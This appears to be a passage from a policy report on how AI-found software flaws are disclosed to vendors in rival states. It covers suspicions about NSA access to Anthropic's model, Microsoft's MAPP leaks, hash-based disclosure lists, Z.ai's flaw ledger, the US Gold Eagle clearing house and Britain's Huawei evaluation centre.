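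These accounts support each other on the main point, that the NSA has the model. The claim that the NSA uses it for offence comes from one newspaper's unnamed sources, although it would be strange for the agency to have such a tool and use it only for defence. Uren (2026) argues in *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* that the NSA and the military's Cyber Command need models from every American AI company, because nobody knows which company's will be best next. If Washington agrees, a Chinese vendor would have the same worry about OpenAI or Google.

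None of these reports claims that Anthropic gives the NSA the flaws it finds for its disclosure programme.

### Why a Chinese vendor might distrust the scanner

A Chinese security manager who receives a report from Anthropic would know most of this. The company refuses to sell to Chinese firms, calls their government's legal powers a threat, and reportedly has engineers inside an agency that spies on China. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked and newspapers published in 2014, the NSA also broke into Huawei's network, partly to learn enough about Huawei's equipment to spy on the customers who bought it.

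A vendor might suspect that a scanner's report is incomplete. The scanner could find 30 flaws in a router, report 27 and keep the three most useful ones for an intelligence agency. The vendor would fix the 27 and feel safer, unaware of the other three. Even an honest scanner would find it very hard to prove that it had reported everything, because the vendor can't see what the scanner's AI model found.

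Delay would look suspicious too. If a scan of Chinese products produced a queue like the one for Anthropic's open-source findings, an American company might hold a flaw for a year before the vendor heard of it, compared with 118 days in the Chinese example. Staff at the triage firms would also know how to trigger each flaw they had reproduced, and the vendor would have no say in who they are or what other clients they have.

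These reasons to doubt the scanner are poor reasons to ignore its report, because the NSA can buy the router and search it with Mythos whether or not Anthropic reports the flaw to anyone. A vendor that refuses the report leaves the flaw open without keeping anything from the NSA. The suspicion is a stronger objection to sharing the tools through a hosted service, because the vendor would then be handing over source code that the NSA can't buy.

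### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft has had to deal with similar suspicions as a vendor that shares information about its own flaws. Since 2008, it has told security companies in its Active Protections Program (MAPP) about flaws in its products shortly before releasing the patches, so that their customers have protection on the first day. Members come from many countries, including China, and agree to keep the information secret.

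Microsoft has publicly blamed a Chinese member for a leak once, in 2012, when code for attacking a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared online soon after the patch. Microsoft concluded that Hangzhou DPTech had broken its confidentiality agreement and expelled the company.

A leak is less certain in two later cases. In early 2021, Chinese hackers broke into mail servers running Microsoft Exchange. The first attacks came in January, before Microsoft had told MAPP members about the flaws, so a MAPP leak can't explain those. But Microsoft gave members details on February 23, a much larger wave of attacks began about five days later, and the patch did not come out until March 2. Microsoft investigated a possible leak but never published a finding.

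The same question came up in July 2025 over SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations. Microsoft warned MAPP members of the flaw on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Attacks started on July 7, one day before the patch. Microsoft attributed them to three groups based in China, and Bloomberg reported that the company was investigating whether details of the flaw had leaked through MAPP. The dates are consistent with a leak, but a researcher had already demonstrated the flaw at a contest in Berlin in May, and other people could have found it independently. The first patch was also incomplete, so attackers could study and bypass it, which may account for many of the later break-ins.

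Microsoft acted without public proof. That August, Bloomberg reported that the company had stopped giving members code that demonstrates a flaw if they are in countries, including China, where companies must report flaws to the government. Those members now get a general written description at the same time as the patch. Microsoft based the restriction on this legal duty rather than on any finding against a particular company, which makes sense because a member that obeys Chinese law may have to pass on what it receives, however honest its staff are.

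A scanner can't copy this policy completely. Microsoft could cut off the Chinese members of MAPP and still patch the flaw in Windows itself, but only the vendor of a Chinese router can fix that router. The scanner can still send the vendor just enough to reproduce the failure, without a finished attack program. The vendor's engineers would take longer to confirm the flaw, but the ministry's copy would be less useful to a hacker.

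### Announcing a flaw without describing it

An organization that scans software can announce that it has found a flaw before describing it. Google and Anthropic both do this, but they reveal nearly opposite information.

| Stage | What Google publishes | What Anthropic publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vendor knows | Nothing | A hash and a date |
| After the report | Vendor, product, date of the report and deadline, within about a week | Status, severity ratings and date of discovery |
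| When the disclosure window closes | Technical details | Project, type of flaw and usually the full record behind the hash |

Google's Reporting Transparency policy is meant to alert companies that build the affected product into their own products. Willis argued in July 2025 that the policy's announcements would not help attackers, because Google would not publish anything that materially helps someone find the flaw.

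That argument is weaker now than it was then. A product's name helps an attacker more when the product is a cheap router, whose firmware a model can search in an afternoon, than when it is Windows, which has so much code that everybody already assumes it contains flaws. Google (2026) told Congress in June about criminals who had used an AI model to help find an unknown flaw and turn it into a weapon, aiming to attack many victims at once. It added that less sophisticated models are good enough for this if someone builds the right software around them. Naming a Tenda router would give such a group a target and up to 90 days to search it.

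Anthropic's list reveals much less. For each finding, Anthropic writes a record with the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the test that triggers it. It then calculates the record's hash with SHA-3-512, a standard formula that gives a completely different result if even one letter changes. The record contains too much detail for an attacker to guess. If Anthropic had hashed only a short entry such as "nginx, memory error", an attacker could have hashed every combination of project and flaw type until one matched.

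If the record that Anthropic later publishes matches the hash, this proves that Anthropic had that exact record when the hash went online. It does not prove the date printed beside the hash, which comes from Anthropic's own files and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Someone who wanted to check when the hash appeared would need to have saved a copy of the list.

A Chinese vendor could make good use of such a list if the scanner sent the full record along with its report. If the record matches a hash published on March 1 and the report arrives on June 1, the vendor knows that the scanner waited three months to report the flaw, and can ask why. Vendors can't detect such a delay from Google's announcements, which come only after the report.

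But the list can't dispel the suspicion that a scanner is keeping the most useful flaws for its government. Its 7,349 entries are a fraction of the candidates that Anthropic's models have produced, and a flaw that Anthropic never meant to report wouldn't appear on it. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing it, the public sees only the hash, the date and the fact of withdrawal. Most withdrawals and duplicates surely have ordinary explanations, but an outsider can't tell a duplicate from a flaw that somebody asked Anthropic to keep secret. A hash also doesn't show who else has read the record. Garrity has found other faults in the list, including missing CVE numbers and severity ratings without the measurements behind them, but these matter less to a suspicious vendor.

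### What a fix gives away

A flaw largely stops being secret when the vendor releases the fix, however well everyone has kept it quiet until then. An attacker can download a router's old and new firmware and use a program to match up their functions, nearly all of which will be identical. If one function in the login page now refuses usernames longer than 100 characters, the old version presumably accepted them, and the attacker can try one on routers that haven't been updated. Even if the vendor hides the change among a hundred others, a model can read them all.

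Open-source projects often reveal a flaw even earlier. Developers usually put the corrected code in a public repository first and release a new version days or weeks later. During that time attackers can read the fix, but ordinary users can't yet install it. The upstream patch gap then adds to the delay for anyone whose router contains the project's code.

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before it is fixed. According to a GovEvents advertisement for a webinar with VulnCheck, attackers used nearly 29 percent of exploited flaws on or before the day the CVE was published, up from 23.6 percent a year earlier. The figure deserves some caution because it comes from an advertisement. If it is about right, attacks on the other 71 percent became known only after the flaw was public, when a fix was often available to study.

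In the timeline above, the Chinese state therefore loses most of its advantage on day 90, because any competent criminal can learn of the flaw from then on. The 30 days before users install the fix may be the most dangerous. Many devices stay unpatched for far longer, as the Hikvision cameras did. A vendor can shorten this period by making its devices install updates automatically, which protects customers from everyone who has learned of the flaw, including both governments.

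## Who would do the scanning

AI developers do most of the scanning now, but government agencies, non-profit groups and inspection centres set up by agreement with a vendor could also do it.

| Scanner | Access to strong models | Money | Legal standing | Freedom from its government | Acceptability to a rival-state vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Best | Ample | Good for open source, uncertain for closed products | Limited | Low |
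| Government agency | Early access by agreement | Ample | Strong at home, weak abroad | None | Lowest |
| Coordinator or non-profit | Has to apply, or use a public model | Small, mostly grants | Depends on its country | Varies | Fair, if based in a neutral country |
| Agreed inspection centre | Depends on the host country | The vendor can pay | Good, because the vendor consents | Low in the main example | High if the vendor wants the market |

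The scanners with the best models are the ones a Chinese vendor has most reason to distrust.

### AI developers and security companies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI own their models and can afford to use them on other people's code. Security companies also do some scanning. Unit 42, the research arm of the American company Palo Alto Networks, used an automated system to scan open-source projects and got 14,090 findings. Only 85 matched publicly recorded flaws, and most of those 85 became public two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found them. Most of the projects had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, so the small overlap may just mean that few other people had looked at them.

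An American AI developer can't promise a foreign vendor that its help will continue. The export order of June 2026 covered access to models, not reports of flaws, but it took effect within hours and made no exception for allies. AI developers also have commercial ties that a vendor might dislike. For example, Cisco, which competes with Huawei, is a founding partner of Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

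### Z.ai's scans of open-source code

American and European maintainers now face the same problem in reverse. The Chinese developer Z.ai opened a public ledger (*披露账本*) of flaws in open-source software on August 14, 2026, the day it announced GLM-5.3. That month the ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 107 of them critical and 990 high-severity.

GLM-5.3 probably doesn't deserve all the credit for finding the flaws. Axios reports that Z.ai attributes them to its GLM models in general, and one of the flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system, has a catalogue number from May. Other organisations did much of the work. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the company Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of the findings and a laboratory at Tsinghua University submitted 325. news.baeke.info (2026) reports that experts reviewed the flaws before Z.ai counted them.

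At least one figure in the ledger looks doubtful: the average of 26.6 years that flaws had gone unnoticed. That would date the average flaw to about 1999, before many widely used open-source projects existed.

The ledger gives less information than Anthropic's dashboard about what happens after a flaw is found. In August Z.ai had published 53 of the flaws and was withholding the other 2,383. The ledger's front page doesn't show how many reports Z.ai had sent, how many maintainers had replied or how many flaws they had patched, so readers can't calculate a patch rate from it.

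Individual entries show that some maintainers abroad have acted. The six entries on the front page include flaws in the Linux kernel, FreeBSD and Apple's Safari browser. All three flaws have CVEs, which the Linux kernel team, FreeBSD and Apple issue for their own software. The kernel team issues a CVE only after it has a fix, so it evidently fixed the flaw. But Z.ai chose to publish these successful cases, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

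Five of the six entries also have a number from the flaw database run by China's Ministry of State Security. This doesn't prove that the ministry knew of the flaws early, because the database also lists flaws that are already public. But Alibaba Cloud's punishment over Log4j shows that Chinese authorities expect to hear promptly about serious flaws in foreign software too. An American company that uses Linux therefore has reason to worry about the 2,383 unpublished flaws, as a Chinese router maker does about Anthropic's list.

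American law may complicate the maintainers' replies. The US Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu. Published open-source code is generally exempt from the export rules, but an American maintainer might need legal advice before discussing an unpublished fix with Z.ai.

Z.ai also offers a scanning service called OpenVuln. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article reposted by ChinaTechNews, describes it as a way to check code repositories for flaws using GLM-5.3. If customers choose what to scan, OpenVuln is closer to tool sharing than to outside scanning. A German company would have to trust a Chinese company with its private code, unless it ran GLM-5.3 on its own machines.

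Z.ai's "Open Source Shield" is closer to Anthropic's programme. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai promised to audit selected open-source projects and provide model access for defensive work. An analyst they quote likens the plan to a Chinese version of Project Glasswing that treats openness as an advantage.

### The American clearing house

The United States has gone further than most governments in organising this work. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearing house. The Treasury had to consult the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The clearing house is supposed to find and confirm flaws, decide which ones need patches first, and stop companies from scanning the same software twice. Participation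 is voluntary.

The administration launched Gold Eagle, an AI-backed initiative for coordinating work on software vulnerabilities, on July 14. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that, at the launch, the government had not explained which agency would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle can't order companies to fix flaws.

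So far, Gold Eagle's main visible job is sorting reports. In August CISA released a tool that screens reports of flaws and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, an online system where finders, vendors and officials can discuss a flaw privately (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). CISA said Gold Eagle adds to private efforts rather than replacing them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

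McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* says that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse was not open to the public and that it was unclear who would be able to use it. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among American water companies, takes part, and its members can apply to join directly (*White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*). K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) expected an early emphasis on banks and warned that the main legal protections for companies that share information would expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed them.

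Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that many experts doubt Gold Eagle will achieve what the government has promised, though they think it could help organisations decide what to patch first. The record of an earlier American system for sharing signs of attacks partly supports their doubts. Participation in that system fell by 65 percent after 2020, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes Gold Eagle. By 2024 the system had only 18 federal participants and 87 others, and a single private platform supplied 89 percent of the public data.

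The order refers to software flaws in general and neither includes nor excludes foreign products, so Gold Eagle could presumably handle a flaw in a Chinese router used by an American water company. But the order doesn't require anyone to tell the Chinese manufacturer. Because the order's purpose is to protect American systems, Gold Eagle has little reason to look for flaws in software used only in China or Russia.

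The NSA's involvement would make Gold Eagle a poor messenger even if it reported every flaw. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which AI models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and can work with it to choose those partners. The NSA also does defensive work. In July, it joined CISA and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands in publishing advice on how to run a disclosure programme (NSA (2026)). But it also spies on foreign networks and helps decide which flaws to keep secret, and a Chinese vendor can't tell which part of the agency will read a report.

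The government has not tried to present Gold Eagle as neutral. In the White House's announcement (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth spoke of "bringing a wartime footing to the cyber domain".

### Coordinators and non-profits

The CERT Coordination Center, which tried to reach Tenda about its routers' hidden password, has been passing reports between finders and vendors since 1988. It normally publishes a flaw 45 days after first contacting the vendor, whether or not a patch exists.

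It has also searched for flaws on a large scale. In 2014 it automatically tested about a million Android apps to see whether they checked the identity of the servers they connected to. More than 20,000 failed, and the centre wrote to their developers. To scan firmware with AI, it would need an account for a strong model, a laboratory for running the devices, and far more people to check the findings.

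The centre would find it harder to become independent, because it belongs to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the US military sponsors. According to The Record, the institute helped build the part of Gold Eagle that receives reports. The centre also developed VINCE, but on September 17, 2026, CISA switched to a new version that it manages itself, and planned to transfer its active cases over the following weeks (Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). That separates the centre from CISA a little, though probably not enough to convince a Chinese vendor that the centre is independent.

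Alpha-Omega is a funding programme of the Open Source Security Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Microsoft and Google started it in 2022 with $5 million. "Alpha" was meant to help the most important open-source projects individually, and "Omega" was meant to scan at least 10,000 others automatically. In practice the programme mostly gives grants, for example to pay security engineers at projects that can't afford them.

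The original plan for Omega is much more practical now that models can search for flaws. The Linux Foundation was a founding partner of Project Glasswing, so it should have less trouble getting access to a strong model than most non-profits. It would mainly need people to check findings and help with patches. Alpha-Omega deals only with open source, though, so it would need a new mandate and legal advice to examine a closed product such as a router.

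The Linux Foundation is also an American organisation that must obey American sanctions, which led the Linux kernel project to remove about a dozen Russians from its list of maintainers in October 2024. A Russian vendor would remember this when it received a report from a related body.

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is more independent of Washington. Its volunteers search the internet for machines with known flaws and warn the owners. Some also look for unknown flaws. In April 2021 DIVD told Kaseya, an American company whose software manages other firms' computers, about several flaws in that software. Although Kaseya cooperated, it had patched only some of them by July 2, when criminals used one it hadn't yet fixed to attack up to 1,500 businesses.

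DIVD is a promising candidate for scanning Chinese products. Dutch prosecutors have had a policy since 2013 that protects many researchers who report flaws responsibly, and American export rules generally don't stop a Dutch group from writing to Hikvision. But DIVD would need money to buy devices for testing and to pay people for work that volunteers can't sustain. It would also need better legal protection for decompiling products, which EU law doesn't clearly provide.

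DIVD's access to models would be unreliable. It could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access tier, which covers independent research, but an order like the one in June would cut off all foreign users, including DIVD. It could use GLM-5.3 without anyone's permission, but that model found far fewer flaws than GPT-6 Sol in the Windows tests. A Chinese vendor might also doubt that the Netherlands is neutral, since the Dutch government restricts sales of chip-making machines to China.

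### Proposals for a neutral body

*We All Depend on Open Source* makes the most developed case for giving this work to a neutral body. The Eclipse Foundation, a Brussels-based organisation that hosts open-source projects, published it about three weeks after the June export order, in response to a new American-led effort to coordinate fixes for open-source flaws. That effort, apparently Akrites, would hold a large collection of unpatched flaws and show them to members early.

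The foundation agrees that maintainers need such coordination but objects to putting it under one country's control. It points to the June order, which cut off even NATO members, and to the CVE catalogue, which nearly shut down in 2025 because its American funding was about to run out. It also warns against each region building a separate system, since divided records would help attackers.

The foundation proposes a network of organisations that follow common disclosure rules. An international group would govern the storage of unpatched flaws, and a binding promise would prevent any government from cutting off access to AI security tools. The foundation cites precedents such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United States proposed but which is based in Vienna and has many member governments.

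The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker than it looks. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a storeroom, but someone can copy a list of flaws without leaving a trace. Nuclear inspection also depends on governments accepting it by treaty. The foundation can't make the US government give up its power over exports, and it doesn't explain why the government would agree.

The proposal also doesn't name a host country or a budget. It is mostly about coordinating reports, so it leaves open who would scan the code. It covers only open source, although many of the worst problems are in closed firmware. It doesn't address Chinese law either. If a company in China belonged to the network and made an affected product, the 48-hour rule could require it to pass what it learned to the state. Excluding every Chinese organisation would avoid this, but would make the network look much less neutral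 to Chinese vendors.

The Eclipse Foundation might be more acceptable to them than most Western organisations. Huawei has been one of its leading members, and one of its projects builds on OpenHarmony, the operating system Huawei started.

Parts of a solution already exist. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed through the United Nations that states should encourage responsible reporting of flaws. The principle is useful, but the agreement didn't set up a body to do the reporting. Switzerland has a non-profit National Test Institute for Cybersecurity, which tests products on its own initiative when nobody else does. It is a national body, but its work is close to what a neutral scanner would do.

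An international membership isn't enough if the organisation is legally American. FIRST, a worldwide association of teams that respond to security problems, is registered in the United States. It suspended Huawei in 2019 because of American export rules, and suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain's arrangement with Huawei is an example of a vendor agreeing to an inspection. Huawei had supplied equipment to BT since 2005, and British officials worried about the risks. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, near Oxford, under an agreement with the government.

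Huawei owned and paid for the centre and employed its staff, though they had high-level British security clearance. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that the company was in effect policing itself. The government then gave GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, a leading role in choosing the senior staff. It also created an oversight board with a senior GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked each year that Huawei's headquarters wasn't interfering.

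The inspectors could read Huawei's source code, but for years they couldn't confirm that it was the code running in British networks. They should have been able to compile the source and get the same binary that Huawei shipped, but Huawei's build process was too disorderly. A flaw might therefore be in the source but not in the product, or the other way round.

In 2018 the oversight board concluded that it could give only limited assurance about the equipment. In a harsher 2019 report, the board found that the software for one 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, some of them very old. A single flaw in OpenSSL might therefore need fixing in dozens of places. The same software made more than 600 calls to memory-copying functions that can cause buffer overflows.

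In 2018 the centre reported several hundred flaws and other problems to British telephone companies. GCHQ's cybersecurity branch attributed them to poor engineering and didn't believe that the Chinese state had planted them.

Huawei fixed many individual flaws but was much slower to correct the practices that produced them. It promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but in its 2019 report the board found no material progress on the problems raised a year earlier. Later in 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment, and British companies had to take unusual steps to protect their networks. Huawei fixed those flaws but introduced another major problem in doing so. In its 2021 report the board described progress in matching the source code to the shipped programs, but no overall improvement in software quality during 2020.

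By then Britain had decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government cited new American sanctions restricting Huawei's chip supply, so better code might not have saved the company's business.

Huawei let people supervised by a foreign intelligence agency read its code because it wanted to sell to British telephone companies. A maker of cheap routers that sells through online shops has no comparable reason to agree. Kaspersky opened a centre in Zurich in 2018 where governments and customers could review its code, but the United States still banned sales of its software in 2024. Other vendors may conclude that inspection won't protect them from a ban.

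AI would make such a centre more useful and probably cheaper. A model could search every release, leaving the specialists to check its findings and match source code to binaries. AI wouldn't have solved Huawei's main problem, because the inspectors were already finding more flaws than the company's engineers could handle.

### Conditions for a neutral scanner

A neutral scanner would need models that no single government could switch off. It could run GLM-5.3 on its own machines and add American models when they were available. It would also need an agreement on record-keeping with any company whose model it used through an account. Otherwise Anthropic, an American company that usually keeps records for 30 days, would have a copy of the flaws, and a Chinese vendor would gain little from the scanner's neutrality.

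The scanner should be based outside the United States, China and Russia, and avoid employing people who have to report its findings to a government. It would still have to obey its host country's laws, so the host would need to promise in writing not to demand information about unpatched flaws. The US government could help by confirming that Americans may work for the scanner even when it reports flaws to sanctioned companies.

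A neutral scanner would probably spend most of its budget on people. GPT-6 Sol cost $37 per finding in the Windows tests, so 1,000 findings would cost $37,000 at that rate. As an illustration, if an engineer costing $800 a day needed one day to check and report each finding, the labour would cost $800,000. Several governments and companies could share the cost so that none of them could close the scanner by withdrawing. Vendors could pay too, as Huawei did, if an outside auditor checked that payment bought no influence.

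The scanner would have to show that it wasn't keeping the best flaws for someone else. Its system could encrypt every candidate finding so that only the vendor could read it, and publish a hash of the complete results before any employee saw them. The vendor could then check that it had received everything from that scan. This wouldn't rule out a second, secret scan, so auditors would also need to inspect the scanner's computers and records.

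The scanning body would have to treat vendors alike. If it examined only Chinese and Russian products, it would look like part of an American campaign. It should scan Cisco's routers as well as Huawei's, with the same deadlines and publication rules. It could also publish how quickly each company fixed its flaws. American vendors would then risk harm from a poor record, and Chinese vendors could see that the rules applied to everyone.

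Finally, the scanner would need some influence over vendors that read its reports and did nothing. Britain's telephone companies were large customers of Huawei, and even they couldn't get it to improve its engineering quickly. A neutral scanner wouldn't be a customer, but large buyers could agree to write contracts that require vendors to have a good record with it. Importers could use the same record when deciding which brands to sell under the EU's new rules.
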